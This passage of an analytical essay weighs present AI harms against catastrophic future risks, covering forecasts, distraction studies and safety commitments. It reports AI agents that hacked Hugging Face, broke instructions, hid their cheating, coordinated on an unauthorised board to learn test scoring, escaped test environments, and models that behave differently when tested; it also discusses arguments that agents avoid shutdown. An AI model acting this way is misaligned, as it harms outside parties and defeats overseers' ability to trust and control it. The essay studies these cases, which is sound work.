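The paper finds no adequate argument for this in the informal literature or in the best-known mathematical result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, they proved that under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, the agent does better by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding being switched off. The paper objects that training does not assign rewards by shuffling them. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that does not mean the person came close to becoming one.

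The paper concludes that the attention governments now give to existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the main arguments on offer fall short. It is fair to expect a strong argument from anyone who wants large sums or new laws. But the danger could still be significant even if the usual arguments for it are bad.

Some of the paper's evidence is also thin. It reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was told to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and refused to give everyone tumours to speed up trials. This is evidence only of what a chatbot says about its conduct. In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke their instructions and covered up their cheating. Breakthrough Journal attributes this to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment and safeguards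 that OpenAI had switched off. Even if that explanation is right, the attack shows that capable agents do not reliably do what people mean, although what they did was still very different from seeking permanent control over humanity.

If the paper persuades a funder that takeover is only a fifth as likely as they had thought, the 200 and the 5 in the example fall to 40 and 1, and the threshold rises from 2.6% to about 23%. But this applies only to work against takeover. The paper's argument is about the goals of AI agents, so it gives no reason to expect less harm from people who use AI to break into hospital networks or make weapons. A funder who finds it convincing might reasonably move money from one future harm to another and leave the budget for present harms unchanged.

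### Tiny chances of vast losses

Expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability, can also let a tiny chance of a huge loss determine priorities. Suppose someone counts all the people who might ever live and puts the loss from extinction at 10^15 units. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a unit of effort prevents extinction is then worth 1,000 units, a hundred times the 10 units of present harm that the same effort would avert for certain. Almost any story about extinction would outweigh almost any help for living people. The capability trend would no longer affect the choice, either. If AI progress slowed so much that the chance fell fiftyfold, a unit of effort spent on preventing extinction would still be worth 20 units, twice what it would achieve against present harm.

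If a funder ignores all chances below some cut-off, the answer depends on how people describe the danger, since someone can divide a one-in-a-million risk into ten separate risks of one in ten million that all fall below it. A better reason to set aside very small chances is that nobody can tell whether the work raises or lowers them. Safety research might prevent a disaster, or it might teach developers something that helps them build dangerous systems sooner. If the chance of each is around one in a trillion and only imagination supports either, the calculation has no answer. This reason no longer applies once there is evidence about which effect is larger.

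The vast loss itself depends on an assumption that people often leave unstated. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed, and argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. A simple version shows why. If humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, the number of centuries it can expect to survive is

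(1 − r) / r

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it will survive four centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. If the risk is 1% per century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because the people saved from this century's danger still face all the later ones.

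Reducing this century's risk yields an astronomical gain only if the danger will soon pass. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, removing this century's risk would gain about 2,000 centuries. Some people expect such a drop in risk, for example because they think a well-controlled superintelligence would protect humanity from everything else. That is a forecast about the distant future, and trends in benchmark scores don't support it.

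Most people who worry about AI do not need numbers that large or that small. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. If a $1 million grant reduced that risk by a millionth of its size, it would save an average of 240 lives, at about $4,200 each, counting only the eight billion people alive now. With the median superforecaster's 0.38%, it would save about 30, at $33,000 each. If the grant reduced the risk by only a billionth of its size, each life would cost a thousand times more. The cost per life can therefore depend much more on the grant's effect, which nobody in the tournament was estimating, than on the dispute between experts and superforecasters, which changes it only about eightfold.

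### Should anyone act on a shaky model?

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model that accompanied AI 2027. The model estimated when an AI system would match the best programmers at an AI company while working much faster and more cheaply. Titotal was most bothered that people were basing life decisions on the model.

The model gave about a 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. On such a curve, the total time for all the doublings is

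4.5 months / 0.1 = 45 months

however many there are, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 wherever it starts. One reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman programmer was still 2026, and the median was 2035. On its own, titotal argued, the past data could not justify the choice of curve. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's results about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. A graph that the forecasters had used to publicise their prediction also turned out not to come from the model at all.

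Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. Correcting the most important one made the model's median date nine months later. After further corrections, some prompted by another critic, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the accelerating curve, saying that if the starting horizon were really 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling should also take much longer, because the pace depends on how capable AI already is.

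They also defended acting on such models. Lifland gave the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which has a high initial cost and pays off over a career. Someone who leaves AI out of that decision is in effect assuming that it will not transform legal work for a long time. He argued that, since everyone has to assume something, an explicit model adjusted by judgement is better than a hunch alone.

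titotal's critique establishes that the model's dates were much less certain than they looked, and that they came largely from the forecasters' choice of curve. It does not establish that early arrival is unlikely. titotal declined to offer another forecast, and recommended plans that can survive extreme uncertainty. But as Lifland pointed out, it is hard to follow that advice without some rough idea of how likely the various outcomes are.

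Lifland is right that any long-term plan must assume something about timing, but that doesn't show this model was better than a hunch. A formula based on the forecasters' intuitions will include any mistakes in them, and the programming can add new ones, as it did here. An explicit model does make it possible for outsiders to find the mistakes, and titotal found them within about two months. The forecasters would need a longer record of results than AI 2027 has so far to show that such models deserve more weight than a simple extrapolation or an informed guess.

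How much the corrections matter depends on the decision. In the allocation example, lowering the estimate from 55% to 30% reduces the harm averted by a unit of future work from 112 to 63.5, still far more than the 10 averted by a unit of work on present harms. If future work is only a tenth as effective, the same change reduces the harm it averts from 11.2 to 6.4, and present work becomes the better choice. A funder in that position should not rely on a model whose estimate moved by 25 percentage points after corrections and improvements.

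How easily a decision can be reversed also matters. Both sides advised against plans that would go badly wrong if the forecast was wrong. A foundation that moved a tenth of its budget because of the first estimate could move it back at the next annual review. A student who left university because the median forecast was August 2027 might not get their place back when the median moved to November 2029.

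## Does attention to future harms take away from present ones?

Many critics think that warnings of AI catastrophe hurt present victims even when no funder has chosen to move money away from present harms, because politicians, journalists and voters have limited attention. This distraction claim became prominent in the dispute of 2023, but the scholars Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had argued in Nature in 2016 that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the risks of systems in use.

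Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a strong version of this claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, comparing AI executives with the US cigarette executives who agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, found a better method by talking about a danger so large that discrimination and deepfakes look minor beside it, and that only the makers of the technology seem able to control. As a result, he says, politicians direct their limited willingness to regulate at something that may never happen, while companies escape scrutiny for harm that is already documented. The companies need not have planned this together, and Kayser-Bril doubts that they did. The linguist Emily Bender describes the tactic as "look over here", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate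 says* (2026).

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to the charge that AI companies warn about future harms out of self-interest. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still distract people from present harms as much as cynical ones would.

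Attention to future harms could draw at least four things away from present ones: public concern, news coverage, money and staff, and legislation. Some of these could decline without the others. For example, people might stay worried about biased software while newspapers stopped covering it and legislators dropped a bill to regulate it.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 different people to test how such narratives affect public concern. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the UK. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

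One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about harms AI is already causing, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

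The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings. The first tests of capability took place in February, and those of likelihood and impact in May.

| What people rated | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
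| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Warnings of catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not consistently reduce their worry about present harms. In every group of the June study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the two changes in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained significant.

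The fall of 0.42 in May just missed that standard and is the only result that favours the distraction claim. The larger June study did not replicate it. The range for June, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible. The May study also differed from the June one in that half of its participants were British and each person rated only one present harm instead of all of them.

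In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. That is a fair conclusion about individual opinion. But reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for years, and people cannot worry about a new harm they never read about. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas governments have limited money and parliamentary time and must choose between them. A survey of concern therefore cannot show what happens to spending or laws.

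Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument. When the study appeared, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also did not think the claim had proved true of the coalitions that influence policy.

### The argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and interviews. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects that distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

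| Claimed effect | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more money could help with present harms too |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent, but executives in other industries have dominated debates without talking about extinction |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little sign of a consistent pattern, though it could distract if it happened |
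| Politicians concentrate on future AI in their proposals | Recent laws and orders have dealt with present harms |

Their best evidence is what politicians did, which was the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in 2023 at the height of the debate over extinction, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

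Their evidence about companies is weaker. They note that OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. They take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of all harms, not to use extinction as a distraction. But a company can talk about extinction in public and still hide the faults of its own products, so the accusation is consistent with both views. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, although readers can check the laws and orders.

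Swoboda and colleagues also deny that the conclusion follows from the four effects, because one cause can sometimes gain attention without another losing it. They do accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might spend a research budget on removing prejudice from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that useless.

Grunewald gathered evidence on this question in 2023, after interest in extinction from AI surged that spring. Google searches for most present harms, and for the people and groups working on them, held steady or rose. Grunewald then used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in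 searches about copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Grunewald considered it weak evidence. One counterexample was the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to extinction.

### News coverage

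Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, before any of his shares had vested. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had roughly 1 million.

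A few weeks before Coxon's post, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the hacks produced only a few headlines, orders of magnitude fewer than Coxon did. They think this is because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas everyone understands the threat of extinction. They conclude that the media favour warnings of extinction over better-grounded concerns.

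This is a rough judgement, not a count of articles, but the gap is probably real. It shows that a prediction can attract far more attention than a past event, but not that the prediction took attention away from the hacks, which had already lost the public's interest before Coxon resigned. His resignation may even have drawn new attention to the hacks, since PBS explained them in its report on him. A better test would be to count stories about other present harms, such as biased lending or unsafe chatbots, before and after September.

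Lichtenberg suggests that a present harm also drew attention to a future one. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also warns that a belief can spread simply because people keep hearing it, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Sharma's.

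### Which warnings move people to act

A campaign needs people to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings were most likely to get people to do so. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Participants saw each message about three times on average, alongside different alternatives. They could not call everything important, as people could with the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's study.

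Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality and mental health did worse, although one unpopular message caused much of the low score for mental health. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

The scores only compare warnings with one another, so a warning of extinction may still have an effect even though others work better. Choosing a message in a survey is also easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw this concern as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger rules, and they also argue for everyday themes on psychological grounds, so an independent replication would be useful.

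Their other evidence supports the same conclusion. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

If these results are right, extinction risk draws little political energy away from other issues. Campaigners who fear catastrophe would do better to talk about jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, which would bring present harms more attention. But winning support this way does not guarantee a law that reduces the risk of catastrophe. A rule that keeps children off companion chatbots would do little to control an AI system that can break into computer networks.

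### Money and staff

The available figures are not enough to determine whether work on future harms has taken money or staff from work on present ones. The most specific figures cover a few grants from two large American foundations to groups that work on present harms. The table lists the recipients that had a grant from the same foundation in both 2021 and 2023, and shows each grant's amount divided by the number of years it covers.

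| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Timnit Gebru founded the second of these groups. In November 2023, ten foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. So funding did not collapse when extinction became a prominent subject. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, and these figures stop in 2023. They also can't show whether the grants would have grown faster without the discussion of extinction.

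Suppose warnings of catastrophe bring $100 million into work on future harms, and $5 million of it would otherwise have gone to work on present ones. Work on present harms then loses $5 million, but it gains overall if the same warnings lead other donors to give it more than that. Calculating the actual effect requires knowing where the money would otherwise have gone.

There is even less evidence on staff. The AI Futures Project counted conference papers and found far more on bias and fairness than on catastrophic misalignment, which suggests that researchers have not abandoned present harms. But the count does not track how many people changed subject. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, argues that ethics centres and safety institutes attract many of the brightest people, who might otherwise be working on enforceable rules. Checking this would require finding out what those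 people would have done instead, and some would surely have taken jobs at AI companies.

His main example is the institute that the UK government set up around the Bletchley summit to test AI models. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

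This is the clearest case of a public body dropping a present harm to concentrate on other dangers. However, those dangers included fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, so the government was favoring security over other concerns rather than future harms over present ones. The change also came more than a year after the debate over extinction peaked, and under a different government, so it is hard to blame on that debate.

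### Legislation

Legislators have limited time, so one bill can displace another more directly than one worry can displace another. Kayser-Bril thinks this happened in the European Union. In September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the act. This sequence fits the distraction claim, but it can't by itself show that fear of extinction led to this push, because companies had strong commercial reasons to oppose the act anyway.

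US states continued to pass laws on present harms. Persuasion, an online magazine, reports that 27 states enacted 73 AI laws in 2025, on subjects ranging from children's online safety to keeping a human involved in healthcare decisions. The two main obstacles it describes to more state laws don't depend on anyone being preoccupied with extinction. They are President Trump's December 2025 order against "excessive state regulation" and AI companies' spending on candidates friendly to the industry.

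The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* says that the more people talk about what AI might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. But it also says the alarm of September 2026 was good news in one respect, because more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation. A bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled in Congress, but states and cities were taking new action.

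Present harms also remained an issue for politicians facing the November 2026 midterm elections. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had welcomed data centres to their states, but Lichtenberg reports that both moved to pause or restrict them over the summer while seeking re-election. Senator Bernie Sanders worked on both present and future harms. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes a bill for a moratorium on data centres that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released in the spring. By September he was also working on legislation to pause AI development. These cases show that a politician can pursue both, but not how many others dropped one for the other.

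Even proof that one bill had displaced another would not settle the argument, because time spent on a bill about catastrophe is a distraction only if the other bill deserved that time more. That depends on how likely the catastrophe is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

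## How can priorities be set so that they hold whether or not the trend continues?

Governments and funders have to set priorities before anyone knows which forecasts of AI progress are right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, but a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

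Both mistakes are easy to make. Some early rules impose extra safety requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on a question, which those rules do not count. Waiting for proof of danger can also be a mistake, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them.

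Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue at today's pace or speed up dramatically by 2030. Someone who doesn't know which to expect can fund measures that would help in every case, commit in advance to act if a test reveals a danger, or spend a little now to keep an option open.

### Measures for three futures

The table shows what some of these measures would achieve in three possible futures. The last row covers a commitment to add safeguards once a model passes a test for a dangerous ability.

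| Measure | Trend continues | Trend slows | Trend stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals new kinds of failure early | Gives people time to learn from each failure | Shows which systems in use are hurting people |
| Cyber defences | Limit attacks by ever better AI, but need constant renewal | Give organisations time to replace old systems | Protect against today's attackers |
| Biological defences | Limit AI-assisted attacks | Limit AI-assisted attacks | Protect against natural epidemics |
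| Liability | Makes developers pay for new harms | Makes developers pay for new harms | Compensates victims of existing systems |
| Safeguards triggered by a test | Take effect soon | Take effect later | May never take effect, so cost little beyond the testing |

The defences are useful in all three futures because criminals can attack and diseases can spread without better AI. A hospital with offline backups can restore its systems without paying a ransom, whether or not the attacker used AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. But a measure that helps in every future can still be poor value in all of them. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well most of these defences work against AI-related harms.

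Incident reporting addresses the dilemma most directly because it provides evidence sooner. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points AI researchers agree on, asks governments to set up more reporting of this kind.

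Liability has a different advantage, which is that legislators only have to decide who pays for a harm, not predict it. At present much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the system, such as someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, so the developer has little financial reason to prevent it. Victims may struggle to prove their case, though, because one company may have built the model, another may have built the application, and a third may have deployed it. Liability is also weakest against catastrophes, since no company can pay more in damages than it is worth.

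Organisations tend to underinvest in measures like these because each one that pays for them gets only a small share of the benefit. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's essential systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was $33.9 billion in 2024.

### Commitments with a trigger

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Most rely on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give novices meaningful help with making biological weapons, the company will protect the model better against theft, restrict who can use it and monitor its use. The required response varies by company. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model at its "high" risk level and requires development to stop at "critical",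 while Microsoft's calls for further review and safeguards at both levels.

Nearly all these triggers concern weapons, cyberattacks or AI that acts or does research by itself. Only a minority of the documents cover harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation, although the method would suit these harms well. For example, a bank could promise to withdraw a lending system if its error rate for any group of customers rose above a stated limit.

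A trigger seems to make forecasting unnecessary, since nothing happens until a test shows that it should. In practice the forecast moves into the safety margin. Suppose a company needs new safeguards before its models can complete 100-hour hacking tasks half the time. It tests its models every six months, and the safeguards take another six months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after one test, so a year goes by before the safeguards are ready. The trigger must therefore be

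100 hours / 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Where to set the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 30 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 12.5 hours |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 1.6 hours |

A trigger of 30 hours would be safe on METR's original trend but far too late if the doubling time were two months. Anthropic's (2026) history of its own policy shows how hard safety margins are to set. An early version of the policy included a sixfold margin for how far a model might scale up, but in October 2024 the company conceded that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence.

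The tests may also miss dangers, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Some developers therefore act when they can't rule a danger out. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models that might have been able to help novices make weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

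### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's policy now sets the threshold at AI doubling the overall pace of AI capability improvement. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, the company judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its sale of shares, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two statements are compatible, since the safety report assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the filing was a forecast of the company's future progress.

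Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on the policy and METR's study of the company. The measurements can't settle whether it had. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone had made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. But METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025, whereas an earlier wording of the policy used the pace of 2018 to 2024, which was probably slower. Today's pace would look faster against that baseline, though not all of the difference would be due to AI.

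The case for acting on a forecast is that safeguards can take longer to build than the dangerous ability takes to arrive. Waiting for observed evidence would be especially risky because acceleration is hard to notice. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately. If AI research is speeding up, there is also less time to correct a late decision.

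However, outsiders can't check an expectation by repeating it, as they can with a test, at least in principle. A company might declare a threshold met early to impress investors, or late to avoid paying for safeguards, and either could pass for honest judgement. It could also change its mind without any new measurement. If the expected speed-up never comes, people may take the next warning less seriously.

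A trigger also matters only if crossing it leads to action. In early 2026, crossing this threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Later that February, the company rewrote the policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, objects that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has released one first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned it might if other developers made no similar commitments. Both accounts can be right, and together they show that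 voluntary triggers are weak because a company has the most reason to loosen one when keeping it would hurt the company most.

A sensible compromise is to require stronger evidence for more drastic responses. A forecast is enough to justify steps that need few resources and are easy to reverse, such as testing more often. Legal restrictions on other people should normally require an observation that outsiders can check. For irreversible harms, waiting for that observation may mean acting too late. A company or government that acts on a forecast should therefore publish its reasons and say what result, by what date, would prove the forecast wrong.

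### Paying to keep a choice open

Preparation can reduce how precisely a company needs to know the doubling time. In the hacking example, the company could build most of the safeguards in advance, so that it could switch them on within a month, and test its models every month. The worst-case delay would then fall from twelve months to two. The trigger could be 82 hours instead of 30 with a seven-month doubling time, and 50 hours instead of 1.6 with a two-month one.

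The best candidates for early action are the slow first stages of large projects. Bengio and colleagues report that companies could make some improvements to the security of model weights fairly quickly, but that securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. Suppose a highly secure data centre needs a year of planning, which costs 2, and two years of construction, which cost 98. Planning now would let it open a year sooner if it were needed. If that extra year would prevent harm valued at 50 in the same units, planning now is worthwhile when the chance of needing the centre is above about 4%. Starting construction now would also risk wasting the other 98.

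Sometimes the easiest way to keep options open is to delay an irreversible step. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model to small groups through its own servers, and stop if anyone discovers a serious danger. Outside researchers lose some months of free access, but the developer can still publish the weights later. Keeping options open also takes continued work, because plans go out of date and inspectors trained for an emergency find other jobs if it does not come.

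### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that hundreds of agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test they were taking.

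The attack was a present harm, because the agents broke into the systems of a company outside the test, but it was also evidence about future harms. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The attack ended, so it did not refute this claim, but it showed that existing agents could organise themselves and pursue a goal for days without human direction.

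The strength of the evidence from such a case depends on the investigation. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR has since asked for much deeper access after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They could also have parts of that data removed to see whether the behaviour changes.

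That last experiment could change priorities substantially. If the agents attacked because of a fault in how one company trained them, that company can correct it and other developers can avoid it. If capable agents tend to behave this way under many kinds of training, controlling them deserves a much larger share of everyone's budget. A funder could pay for the investigation without first deciding whether the money was for present or future harms.

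### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" route to AI catastrophe, in which many smaller harms interact and gradually weaken the systems a society depends on. Eventually, a shock that the society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. AI catastrophe is usually pictured instead as a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

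Her example is set in 2040. Fake images and targeted propaganda have made people distrust what they see and hear, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

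Weakening several defences at once can greatly raise the chance that they all fail together. Suppose a society survives a severe shock unless its power supply, financial system and public cooperation all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If smaller harms raise each chance of failure to 30%, the chance that all three fail rises to 2.7%, which is 27 times as high. Both probabilities would be higher if one failure could trigger another, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

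Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that the coronavirus pandemic showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic does show that shocks spread, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies and supply chains recovered. Her scenario also relies on more than small harms. It includes a cyberattack on three continents, which would be a catastrophe in itself and would probably need more capable AI than most present harms do. She offers the scenario as an illustration and does not estimate its probability.

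The idea is still useful for setting priorities, because this danger depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how capable the best models are. Even if the capability trend stopped, companies and governments would go on adopting existing systems. Kasirzadeh therefore wants separate bodies to monitor AI's effects in each sector and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced systems. She also wants researchers to take the study of compounding social harms as seriously as the study of superintelligence.

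She acknowledges that her argument does not make every present harm existential. Propaganda that destroys trust in public health advice weakens a defence everyone shares, but Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest probably did little to make civilisation more fragile. The arrest was still a serious injustice, and the case for preventing others like it does not depend on any link to extinction.

### Where the trade-offs remain

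Some work addresses only present harms, such as compensating the Kenyan content moderators, and some addresses only future ones, such as research on controlling a superintelligence. A fund limited to measures that help with both would neglect these causes, however strong the case for each.

Shared measures also involve choices. An office that collects incident reports has to decide whether to hire experts in lending discrimination or in the behaviour of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice in the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but they left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, expecting other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover the wider effects. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do cover them.

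Measures against one harm can also worsen another. AI that finds software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers, and checking who uses a powerful model requires companies to collect more personal data. A government could watch its critics with a system built to detect dangerous uses of AI, and such surveillance is one of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

### When to change the allocation

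In the allocation example, the best division of effort depended as much on how well the work succeeded as on when the danger arrived. A review should therefore look for evidence of both.

| Observation | Change to consider |
|---|---|
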